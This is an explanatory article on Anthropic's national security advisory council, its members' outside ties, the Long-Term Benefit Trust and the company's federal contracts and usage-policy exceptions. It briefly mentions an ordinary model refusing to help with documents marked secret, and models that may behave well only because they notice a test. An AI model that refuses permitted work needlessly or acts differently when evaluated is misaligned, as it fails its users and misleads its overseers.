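# Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council

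## The council and its stated remit

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that makes the Claude AI models. Seven people founded it in 2021, including the siblings Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

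On 27 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council (the Council). Its eleven members were two former US senators and nine former officials and congressional advisers, drawn from both parties. A month earlier, the company had reached an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Sriram, reporting for Reuters, described the aim as deeper ties with Washington and allied governments, and noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a dedicated council of this kind.

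### The remit, clause by clause

The remit is short, and Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* reprints it almost word for word for an audience of intelligence contractors. The Council's general aim is to help Anthropic support the US government and "closely allied democracies" in building and keeping "enduring technological advantages" at a time of strategic competition. The remit then lists the Council's specific tasks.

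The longest clause concerns products. Members are to help "identify and develop high-impact applications" that strengthen the US and its close allies, in fields "ranging from cybersecurity to intelligence analysis to scientific research". Anthropic gave no examples, but members might advise on which jobs take up analysts' time, which of those a language model could do tolerably well, and which would be disastrous if the model got them wrong. A company selling to an intelligence agency needs to know this, and much of it never appears in a public tender. Someone who ran cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, or who ran a national nuclear laboratory, already knows it. Eleven part-time advisers presumably don't write software, so "develop" probably means commenting on design, such as what a tool would have to do before an agency could put it on a classified network, or how an analyst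 would check its output.

Under a shorter clause, members will help Anthropic "deepen our public-private partnerships", which in this setting means ordinary contracts as well as standing arrangements with an agency, such as joint testing of models or a shared research project. The wording is broad enough to cover an adviser explaining to Anthropic what an agency is worried about or telephoning a former colleague.

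Under the last clause, members are to back high standards for the industry, so that AI companies compete in a "race to the top" over national security uses that are both effective and "responsible". Anthropic often uses "race to the top" to mean that a company with visibly good practices puts pressure on its rivals to match them. Such a standard might be a shared test that a model must pass before an agency lets it summarise intercepted messages, or an agreed rule on when a human has to review the model's output.

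This clause leaves the most room for safety advice, meaning advice intended to reduce harm from the company's models, including advice to restrict or refuse a use. But it is still tied to the commercial clauses. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of its governance, says the company can encourage such a race only if it is "a viable company", commercially as well as technically. On that theory, winning government customers is part of how Anthropic gains influence over standards. Someone who accepts the theory will see little tension between the clauses, while someone who doesn't will see a remit that is mainly about sales.

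Sriram describes the Council as shaping standards for "security, ethics and compliance", which is a generous paraphrase of its remit. The remit doesn't contain the words "ethics", "compliance" or "safety"; the closest word is "responsible". It also uses mild verbs for what members do, "help" and "support", and doesn't have them review, approve or oversee anything.

### What Anthropic left unsaid

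The remit and the eleven member entries do not describe how the Council runs. No member has the title of chair. Anthropic did not specify term lengths, a meeting schedule, or a person or committee to whom the members report. It did not commit to publishing their advice or to explaining decisions that go against it. It also did not state that members could block a decision.

It is also unclear what the members have access to. Advice on how an intelligence agency should use Claude is more useful from someone who has tried Claude Gov, the versions Anthropic built for national security customers, and has read the internal test results. An adviser working only from slides is in a much weaker position to advise, and especially to object.

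Young technology companies often pay advisers in shares, and any shares Anthropic granted in August 2025 would since have multiplied in value. A Reuters report, carried by KSL as *Who controls powerful AI?*, put the company's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion in October 2026. There is no evidence that any Council member received shares, but no published rule forbids it. Knowing whether any did would help readers judge how freely members could advise Anthropic to turn down a contract.

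Sriram's launch report doesn't fill any of these gaps. The cover pages of the 2026 prospectus don't mention the Council, but that means little because those pages are meant to explain share classes. The terms could still be on record somewhere less obvious.

Anthropic has disclosed more about another body of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so its silence about the Council isn't simply its usual practice. It has named the Trust's chair, stated the trustees' terms, and said in its 2026 notice of a new trustee that trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time and service.

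### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board

The Trust is the body most easily confused with the Council, partly because Richard Fontaine sits on both, but their powers are very different. Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was already a trustee when Anthropic named him to the Council.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Anthropic changed how directors are elected in 2023, when it created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the Trust. The stock carries the right to elect and remove a number of directors that would grow to a majority within four years. It pays nothing and has no vote on other shareholder business. The Trust is a "purpose trust", meaning the trustees manage it for a purpose (the same as the company's) instead of for named beneficiaries. Anthropic's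 board picked the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their successors, in consultation with the company, for one-year terms, the length Anthropic set in 2023.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees in the Trust's five seats as of late October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive and the chair; Fontaine; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar held the fifth seat from January 2026 until August, when he left to become Anthropic's first global affairs officer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). A person familiar with the arrangement told Weinberg, a reporter for The Information, that trustees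 earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings.

The board itself has seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out from the company's charter that before the share sale the Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and that its fourth seat had been empty since a resignation in May. The seat was still empty in late October, so the Trust had chosen only three of the six directors and wasn't using its right to a majority. As loops reads the charter, the chief executive breaks a tie.

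The founders now effectively control the other three seats. They jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder business, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

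The Trust's power has other limits. One of its four directors holds a specially designated seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, explains that if the trustees nominate someone to that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains that the required supermajority rises over time, as the technology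 grows more powerful.

Accounts differ on whether the trustees can stop a particular decision. The Wall Street Journal, in an article Bilanz published in translation as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the Trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic hadn't disclosed. Anthropic's 2023 account describes a more limited right to receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one such action, and supposes that the trustees would then act through their directors. This narrower reading seems safer unless a clause granting a veto comes to light. Even on this reading, the trustees can replace directors who ignore them, while the Council has no comparable power.

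Jacob Davis's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (Jacobin, 2026) treats Fontaine's place among the trustees as a sign that the company and the national security establishment are merging. For concerns about formal control, the Trust is more relevant than the Council, because Fontaine's vote as a trustee helps choose directors, while Anthropic has not described any vote attached to his Council seat.

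### Evaluators and federal committees

Outside evaluators have a different role, which is to test models and examine the company's safety claims. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in "An update on independent evaluators", that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports, so the six can tell the public that the company is wrong about something, based on what they saw inside.

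The Council's name resembles those of federal advisory committees, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 doesn't cover it, because Anthropic set it up to advise Anthropic. The Act covers groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice. These groups must announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public unless an exemption such as secrecy applies, and keep minutes and records that outsiders can inspect. Fontaine served for four years on one of them, the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leadership. The Act might apply if an agency began using the Council as its own source of group advice, but the Supreme Court read that test narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), a case about a bar association committee that vetted judges for the government.

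| Body | Who appoints | What members see | What they can compel | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Council | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Nothing in the stated remit | No stated duty to publish |
| Board of directors | The Trust (four seats); in effect the founders (three) | Company plans and accounts | Company decisions, including who is chief executive | The filings required of a listed company |
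| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Notice of certain major actions; often, board meetings | Election and removal of most directors, within limits | No regular public reports required |
| METR's embedded staff | METR, by agreement with Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | No decision power announced | Their own reports, with narrow redactions |
| Federal advisory committee | The president, an agency or Congress | What the agency shows them, sometimes classified | Nothing; the agency decides | Meeting notices, minutes and records, with exemptions |

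### Later members and present status

Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it looked forward to announcing more members "in the coming months", as its research and its partnerships with public institutions advanced. It doesn't appear to have done so. Web and news searches found no twelfth member, and a copy of the announcement stored on 18 September 2026 still describes a group of eleven. The company tied the expansion to progress with public institutions, so its open conflict with the Pentagon in 2026 may be part of the reason, but that is a guess.

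The same searches found no notice that Anthropic has dissolved the Council. This is weak evidence, because companies seldom correct old announcements, and a group with no published terms or meetings could stop working without anyone outside noticing. As of December 2026 the Council most likely still exists, with the original eleven as its only announced members.

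## The eleven members and their other ties

At the start of 2025, at least five of the Council's eleven members still had full-time government jobs. By late August all five had left, and Anthropic had named them as advisers. The table combines Anthropic's biographies of the members, as reprinted by Intelligence Community News, with the dates members left office. "Not established" doesn't rule out a change. People with careers like these move often, and some of the eleven have probably taken new posts.

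| Member | Highest office | Left government | Other posts in August 2025 | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | US senator for Missouri (Republican) | January 2023 | Chairman of Leadership Strategies at HB Strategies; boards of Nightwing and Tenet Healthcare | Not established |
| David S. Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | January 2025 | Lecturer at Yale Law School | Not established |
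| Richard Fontaine | Associate director on the National Security Council staff; later a senior Senate aide | About 2009; part-time Pentagon adviser until 2025 | Anthropic trustee; head of the Center for a New American Security; executive director at the Trilateral Commission | Still a trustee and head of the think tank in October 2026 |
| Christopher Fonzone | Assistant attorney general, Office of Legal Counsel | January 2025 | None listed | Not established |
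| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Under secretary of energy and head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | November 2020 | Chief executive of Wolverine Global | Not established |
| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson | Date not established | Senior director at the telecoms group VEON; member of a congressional commission on China | Not established |
| Jill Hruby | Under secretary of energy and head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | January 2025 | None listed | Not established |
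| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer | Date not established | Hoover Institution; Special Competitive Studies Project; member of the same commission on China | Not established |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency | May 2025 | None listed | Not established |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense | June 2019 | Chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems; boards of Leidos and CAE | Boeing bought most of Spirit in December 2025 |
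| Jon Tester | US senator for Montana (Democrat) | January 2025 | Fellow at the University of Chicago; analyst at MSNBC | Not established |

### What the less familiar offices do

Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby both ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, under different presidents. The agency is a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy that maintains America's nuclear warheads. The United States hasn't conducted a nuclear test since 1992, so the agency uses laboratory experiments and some of the world's largest supercomputers to judge whether ageing warheads would still work and whether they could go off by accident. It also supplies reactors for the Navy's ships and works to secure weapons material abroad. Contractors run its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Hruby directed Sandia before she led the agency, so she has worked for both a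 government contractor and the agency that hires it.

Fonzone led the Office of Legal Counsel, a small group of lawyers in the Justice Department. The office tells the White House and agencies whether they may lawfully take an action, such as starting a surveillance programme or striking a target abroad. The executive branch treats its opinions as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. Many of these questions never reach a court, so the office's opinion is final in practice. Fonzone had earlier been the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies. He therefore knows unusually well what the agencies' own lawyers already forbid, which a company needs to know when it sets rules on how agencies may use its models.

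The National Security Agency is best known for intercepting foreign communications, but its cybersecurity directorate, created in 2019, protects classified and military networks, sets encryption standards for them and warns defence contractors about foreign hackers. Luber took over the directorate in 2024, near the end of a 38-year civil service career. He had also been executive director of US Cyber Command, which defends the military's networks and attacks those of adversaries.

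Tester used to chair the Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense. Congress generally passes one law on what the Pentagon may do and another that pays for it. The subcommittee drafts the Senate's version of the spending law, which also funds most of the intelligence agencies. Its chair can increase or cut a programme's funding, or attach conditions to it. Anthropic put the spending Tester oversaw there at $800 billion. Someone who has done that job knows which programmes are in trouble and roughly how long a new one takes to go from a good demonstration to a line in the budget.

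### The party balance

Judging by their biographies, five members come from the Republican side (Blunt, Fontaine, Gordon-Hagerty, Hodges and Shanahan) and five from the Democratic side (Cohen, Fonzone, Hruby, Kuiken and Tester). Luber was a career official.

Party labels fit some members better than others. Blunt and Tester won elections as party candidates, but Shanahan came to the Pentagon after more than three decades at Boeing, and Hruby came from the weapons laboratories. Gordon-Hagerty worked on the National Security Council staff under Bill Clinton long before Donald Trump appointed her. Fontaine advised the Republican senator John McCain, including in the 2008 presidential campaign, and later served on the Defense Policy Board during the Biden administration.

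The balance also looks different when judged by who knew the people in power in August 2025. None of the eleven biographies includes a political post in the second Trump administration. Luber worked under that administration for about four months, but as a civil servant, and Hodges's commission seat comes from Congress. It is not established whether any member has taken such a post since.

Three members held posts in Trump's first administration, and two of them left awkwardly. Shanahan withdrew from consideration for permanent defense secretary in 2019, and Gordon-Hagerty resigned in 2020 after disputes with the energy secretary. Hodges, the third, probably had the most current Republican connections, since his former boss was still Speaker of the House. Cohen, Fonzone and Hruby had all left Joe Biden's administration in January 2025. The council was therefore evenly split by party, but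 its most recent executive-branch experience was mostly under Biden.

### Expertise by field

Congress is the most common main field in the members' biographies, with four members (Blunt, Tester, Hodges and Kuiken). Two members (Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby) come from nuclear weapons and two (Cohen and Luber) from intelligence and cybersecurity. Fonzone is a government lawyer, Shanahan's field is defence manufacturing and procurement, and Fontaine's is foreign policy. These groupings are a little arbitrary, since Cohen is also a lawyer who ran the Treasury's work on terrorist financing, and Blunt sat on the Senate's intelligence committee and later chaired the advisory board of the agency that analyses satellite imagery.

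None of the biographies includes research in AI or AI safety, but several members have dealt with AI in management or policy roles. Luber's directorate housed the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, set up in 2023 to help protect AI systems from theft and tampering. As deputy secretary of defense, Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who ran that centre, is a different person. Kuiken advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to study technological competition with China. Schmidt was also an early investor in Anthropic.

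On safety, Hruby can explain how a weapons laboratory keeps one person's mistake from becoming a catastrophe, and Luber can explain how a foreign intelligence service would try to steal a model. Neither appears from their biographies to have the background to examine a model's training and judge whether it behaves well only because it has noticed a test. Anthropic employs many people who work on that problem and may, sensibly, have chosen advisers to supply what it lacked. But on technical questions the Council would depend on what Anthropic's staff told it. By contrast, the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as Anthropic listed them in 2023, included Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

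Every member's government career was American, though Anthropic wants the Council to help it support "closely allied democracies". No member is a retired general or admiral. "Public sector" is in the Council's name, but nobody on it made a career of running schools, hospitals, benefits or tax collection, where most public employees work and a faulty model could do plenty of harm. No biography shows a career in civil liberties either, though Fonzone's legal work must often have involved them.

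### Company boards and a commission on China

A tie here means a job or public duty that might give a member a reason to prefer one piece of advice over another. It isn't evidence that anyone gave bad advice. Few people with recent senior experience have no ties, although the August 2025 biographies of Fonzone, Hruby and Luber listed no other current post.

Blunt is a chairman at HB Strategies, an affiliate of the law firm Husch Blackwell that sells lobbying and advice on dealing with government. If he told Anthropic that it needed more help in Washington, he would be recommending the kind of service his firm sells. The firm's clients might also want things from Congress that Anthropic doesn't. His biography doesn't link the firm to Anthropic.

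Blunt also sits on the board of Nightwing, a cyber and intelligence contractor formed in 2024 from a business that the defence company RTX sold. Nightwing could be a customer for Claude, a partner in a bid, or a competitor if Anthropic built tools that did the work of Nightwing's analysts. Its business overlaps directly with the Council's remit, which includes identifying applications in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis.

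Shanahan's seat on the Leidos board raises the same issue on a larger scale. Leidos earns most of its revenue from the US government, much of it by building and running software for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and it has to decide whose AI models to put in its products. Shanahan could tell Anthropic, from experience, what a big contractor needs before it will rely on an outside model. But as a director he owes a duty of loyalty to Leidos. If he learned through the Council that Anthropic planned to sell directly to an agency Leidos served, Leidos would want to know, and he presumably couldn't tell them. Directors usually handle such conflicts by recusal, which means leaving the room and taking no part in the decision. Anthropic hasn't published a recusal rule for the Council.

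His other posts bear on it less. Spirit AeroSystems made aircraft fuselages, and CAE, a Canadian company, sells flight simulators and military training.

Besides holding private jobs, Hodges and Kuiken were both members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its members. The commission makes annual recommendations to lawmakers and officials, but it can't pass or enforce laws itself.

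The first recommendation in the commission's 2024 report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. The commission also wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI companies, and Anthropic is an obvious candidate for such a contract. Kuiken was a commissioner at the time and joined the Council about nine months later. Nothing suggests that he had Anthropic in mind, and Anthropic more likely wanted him because he had already thought hard about AI and China. Still, congressional readers of the commission's later reports would want to know that, from August 2025, he and Hodges were advising Anthropic while also advising Congress on policies that could make or cost the company a great deal of money.

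Hodges's employer, VEON, owns mobile phone networks in countries including Ukraine, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Its commercial interests may therefore differ from the interests of the American government, which the Council is meant to help Anthropic serve.

### Fontaine's three roles

Fontaine has the most complicated position of the eleven. He is a trustee who helps choose Anthropic's directors, an adviser on its government business, and the head of a think tank that publishes on AI policy.

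He became a trustee in June 2025, less than three months before Anthropic announced the Council. Anthropic presented the appointment as a way to add national security experience to the Trust, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, tied it to keeping democratic nations in the lead on responsible AI development. The Council has much the same aim. He has also kept his think-tank job. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* (Kahn, 2026) listed him as chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in October 2026.

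How much Fontaine's two roles at Anthropic matter depends on what the trustees are for. When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it wrote that it did not expect trustees to intervene in "our ordinary commercial strategy". They would deal with long-range matters, such as whether the company tests its models properly for catastrophic risks. The Council helps Anthropic find government applications and deepen partnerships, which looks a lot like ordinary commercial strategy, so Fontaine's seat has him doing work that Anthropic expected trustees to stay out of.

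In its July 2026 notice of Ben Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic described the Trust as a check on how the company "develops and deploys AI". Selling Claude to an intelligence agency is one way of deploying it. If such a sale went badly, the trustees might have to decide whether the directors had supervised it properly, and one of those trustees might have advised the company to make the sale. People find it hard to judge a plan they helped draw up, even when they have no financial stake in it.

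There is a decent case for Fontaine serving on both the Council and the Trust. Outside overseers often fail because they know too little, and a trustee who hears about government projects early can raise concerns with people with real power over the board. Without him, the Council would have no member with formal power at Anthropic. He is one of four trustees, so the others could outvote him or ask him to sit out a decision. Whether they ever have is not public. Anthropic gave no recusal terms when it announced his appointment to the Trust.

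Money is probably a smaller worry here than it first appears. Trustees must hold no equity in the company, so Fontaine could not have accepted shares for serving on the Council without breaking that condition. The company could still pay him a fee for Council work on top of his trustee pay, and it hasn't disclosed whether it does.

Other trustees have stepped down to avoid conflicts with their other roles. Jason Matheny, one of the first five trustees, runs the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He left in December 2023 to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at the government's US AI Safety Institute.

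Matheny's case is the closest to Fontaine's, since both ran think tanks that tried to influence security policy. RAND depends far more on government contracts than CNAS does, which may be why Matheny thought he had to choose. But he cited RAND's policy initiatives as his reason, and CNAS has those too.

The Trust evidently has no general rule against think-tank heads serving as trustees. When Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) said he was still president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and planned to leave that July. He gave up his seat only because he was joining the company's staff, as Anthropic confirmed. The Trust therefore seems to keep trustees separate from the company's employees, but not from its advisers.

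### The Center for a New American Security

CNAS is a mid-sized Washington think tank that calls itself bipartisan. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile from a conservative watchdog group, puts its 2024 revenue at about $14.1 million. The profile describes CNAS's leaders as former Democratic officials, but CNAS's chief executive spent years working for McCain.

The think tank's staff write and speak about issues in which Anthropic has a direct interest, including military AI and controls on selling advanced chips to China. The clearest example came in March 2026, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. At a CNAS event, its executive vice president, Paul Scharre, argued that the designation made little sense when the military had used the company's tools in operations in Iran,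 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump's 'Messy Public Breakup' Will Harm Both* (2026). Scharre has written about military AI for many years and could easily have reached that view without Fontaine's influence. But to weigh his argument properly, listeners needed to know that his chief executive advised and helped oversee the company he was defending.

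*Richard Fontaine*, CNAS's online biography of him, discloses part of the connection. It lists his seat on the Trust and his post at the Trilateral Commission, which Jacobin describes as a private membership organisation of officials, executives and academics from Europe, East Asia and North America. The biography omits the Council and doesn't indicate whether he steps aside when colleagues write about Anthropic or its competitors.

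Under its published funding rules, CNAS acknowledges its donors on its website every year and generally refuses anonymous gifts, with occasional exceptions for individuals. It sends each donor a letter stating that CNAS keeps full control over any work the gift pays for. CNAS does not lobby or take institutional positions, so Scharre's view of the designation is formally his own.

These are good rules for keeping a donor from dictating a report, but they weren't written for a chief executive who is also a trustee at a company his researchers study. Even without a donation, a junior researcher might soften a criticism of Anthropic because of the boss's position there. There is no evidence that this has happened, though it would be very hard to detect. CNAS also tells prospective corporate partners that they can "shape strategic policy conversations", which seems slightly at odds with its promise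 of independence.

It is not established whether Anthropic gives money to CNAS. The known donors have differing interests. InfluenceWatch records that in fiscal year 2020 the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and the US State Department each gave at least $500,000, and that Google, Microsoft and Leidos also gave. Google is now one of Anthropic's main competitors and a large investor in it. Shanahan sits on the board of Leidos, a contractor.

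In October 2020 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy gave the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) $116,744 for projects on AI and security. Open Philanthropy's main funder was the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who later invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Anthropic didn't exist when the grant was made, so it shows little more than a shared circle of donors.

Fontaine's connections to the Pentagon have weakened. He served on the Defense Policy Board until 2025, the year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of the department's advisory boards. In 2026, according to InfluenceWatch, the Pentagon announced that it would limit institutional ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS.

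## Anthropic's federal business when the council was formed

Anthropic had been selling to the US government for more than a year before it announced the Council. By August 2025 its models ran on classified networks, it had an agreement with the Pentagon, and federal agencies could order Claude from a standard price list. The Council therefore wasn't responsible for Anthropic's entry into the federal market. Some members may have advised the company informally before the announcement, but there is no evidence of that.

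### From Amazon's cloud to the Pentagon

Anthropic started its federal business by putting Claude in data centres that agencies already trusted. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, runs separate facilities for government customers. In June 2024, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet went on sale there, including in a marketplace reserved for the intelligence agencies, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Anthropic had already worked with the Department of Energy to test a model for nuclear risks, but as safety work rather than a sale.

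Palantir makes software that brings an organisation's scattered data into one system, and most of its early customers were government and defence bodies. On 7 November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced that intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform (TechPowerUp, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, 2024). The partnership gave Claude users, because Palantir already had the contracts, the security approvals and analysts who used its software every day. It also gave Palantir a better language model than it could build itself. The tasks on offer were fairly dull ones, such as reviewing documents and finding patterns in large amounts of data.

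Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that Anthropic chose Thiyagu Ramasamy to lead its public sector business in early 2025. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models that June, when agencies were already using them. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists better handling of foreign languages, intelligence documents and cybersecurity data among the improvements. The models also "refuse less when engaging with classified information". An ordinary model may treat a page marked secret as a leak and decline to help, which would make it useless to an analyst who works only with secret documents. Anthropic put Claude Gov through the same safety testing as its other models.

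In July the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory extended Claude to its entire staff of about 10,000. About 3,200 of them had seen it in use at an event in March, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists*. The planned uses included fusion research, computational biology and predicting how a radioactive or chemical release would spread.

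On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement" with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic agreed to find uses for its models with the department, build working prototypes trained further on military data, and help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received awards with the same ceiling that day, and that OpenAI had won one in June. The Pentagon had therefore committed up to $800 million to four rival suppliers, and Anthropic had no special position among them.

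Civilian agencies were next. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, added Claude to its schedule, a catalogue of products with agreed prices and terms. Then, on 12 August, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would supply Claude to agencies in all three branches of government for $1 each, for up to a year. The offer included technical help with setup, but Congress and the courts still had to give their own approval. Engadget's *Anthropic offers its Claude AI model to the federal government for $1* noted that OpenAI had made an almost identical offer a week earlier. Anthropic was therefore at least partly matching a competitor.

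### How a software company sells to the government

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how agencies run competitions, what accounts suppliers keep and who owns the results. A prototype agreement like Anthropic's is exempt from most of these rules. Congress created these agreements to attract companies that don't normally do defence work and would find the usual rules too much trouble. The two sides can negotiate terms much as private companies would. The Pentagon can generally award a production contract without a second competition if it held one for the prototype and the prototype succeeded.

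A contract ceiling is a limit on spending, and the Pentagon's AI office would spend the full sums only if it exercised all its options, which it was free not to do. The office also isn't the main user of what it buys. Even if a demonstration impresses the office, a programme manager in a service such as the Army must still agree to pay for the tool from that service's budget. Young software companies mostly find the right managers only after wasting a year on the wrong ones. Patrick Shanahan, who had managed the Pentagon day to day as deputy secretary, would know which managers had both a problem the tool could solve and the money to buy it.

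The budget calendar is even tighter. Anthropic's agreement was due to end in July 2027, and the next budget year, fiscal 2028, begins that October. The Pentagon would draw up its request for that year during 2026 and send it to Congress in early 2027. So if Anthropic wanted funding to be available when the prototype finished, someone inside the department had to start asking for it within about a year of the signing. Congress also often passes its spending laws late, and agencies then usually continue at the old funding level and can't start new programmes. Jon Tester had seen this process from the Senate, which helps approve the spending.

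Before an agency puts its data into outside software, an official must also formally accept the security risk. Civilian agencies share much of the work of assessing cloud software through a programme called FedRAMP, whose strictest level, High, covers sensitive but unclassified data. Claude for Government, the version in the $1 offer, met that level. The Pentagon uses its own scale, and Claude ran inside Palantir at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to secret, one step below top secret, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Anthropic needed Amazon and Palantir in large part because building on an already approved host saves a newcomer much of the approval work.

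Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, so the host has to bring a model in and run it there. Anthropic can't update or fix it as it would for a bank. Dave Luber, who used to help protect such networks, could warn the company early about designs that the agencies' security staff would reject.

Agencies that buy from the GSA schedule can go through a reseller. Carahsoft, a Virginia company, holds the schedule contract, takes the agency's order and pays Anthropic. The agency also accepts a separate set of terms from Anthropic, the *Commercial Terms of Service* for these buyers. Under these terms, the agency must follow the usage policy and answer reasonable questions about how it is using Claude. If the agency breaks the terms, Anthropic may cut off its access immediately, as far as the law permits.

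The law may leave Anthropic little room to cut off a federal agency that breaks its usage policy. Another clause in the same terms obliges Anthropic to keep performing while a dispute with an agency is unresolved, and to comply with the decision of the agency's contracting officer. GSA's standard clauses have a similar effect, since a supplier who thinks an agency has broken a software licence normally has to file a claim and keep supplying the software in the meantime. A government lawyer such as Christopher Fonzone would have doubted straight away that Anthropic could cut off an agency as it does a spammer, although the usage policy read alone gives that impression.

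A second weakness in the terms is that Anthropic has no access to what a customer types or what Claude answers when the customer runs Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic usually enforces its policy by monitoring use, but here it has to rely on the agency's honesty, the questions it is entitled to ask, and Claude's tendency to refuse. All three are harder to check on a classified network.

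### What government customers could and couldn't do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force when it formed the Council, dated from 6 June 2024. The policy applied to everyone and prohibited several things that governments do routinely. Customers could not use Claude to produce, modify or design weapons, or to identify content for a government to censor. They also could not use it to track a person's location or communications without consent, and the examples of forbidden tracking included facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications". Police forces could use Claude for office work such as summarising documents, and for finding missing persons, but for no other official law enforcement purpose.

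The policy then let Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adjusted the restrictions to those customers' legal powers, if it judged the safeguards adequate. One set of exceptions, which Anthropic described in its June 2024 announcement, allowed carefully selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to uncover human trafficking, a covert influence campaign or preparations for a military attack. The bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

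That 2024 list doesn't name domestic surveillance, but it was still barred. The general policy forbade tracking anyone without consent, in the United States or abroad, and the exception covered only foreign intelligence. Anthropic's later wording of the exceptions names domestic surveillance explicitly.

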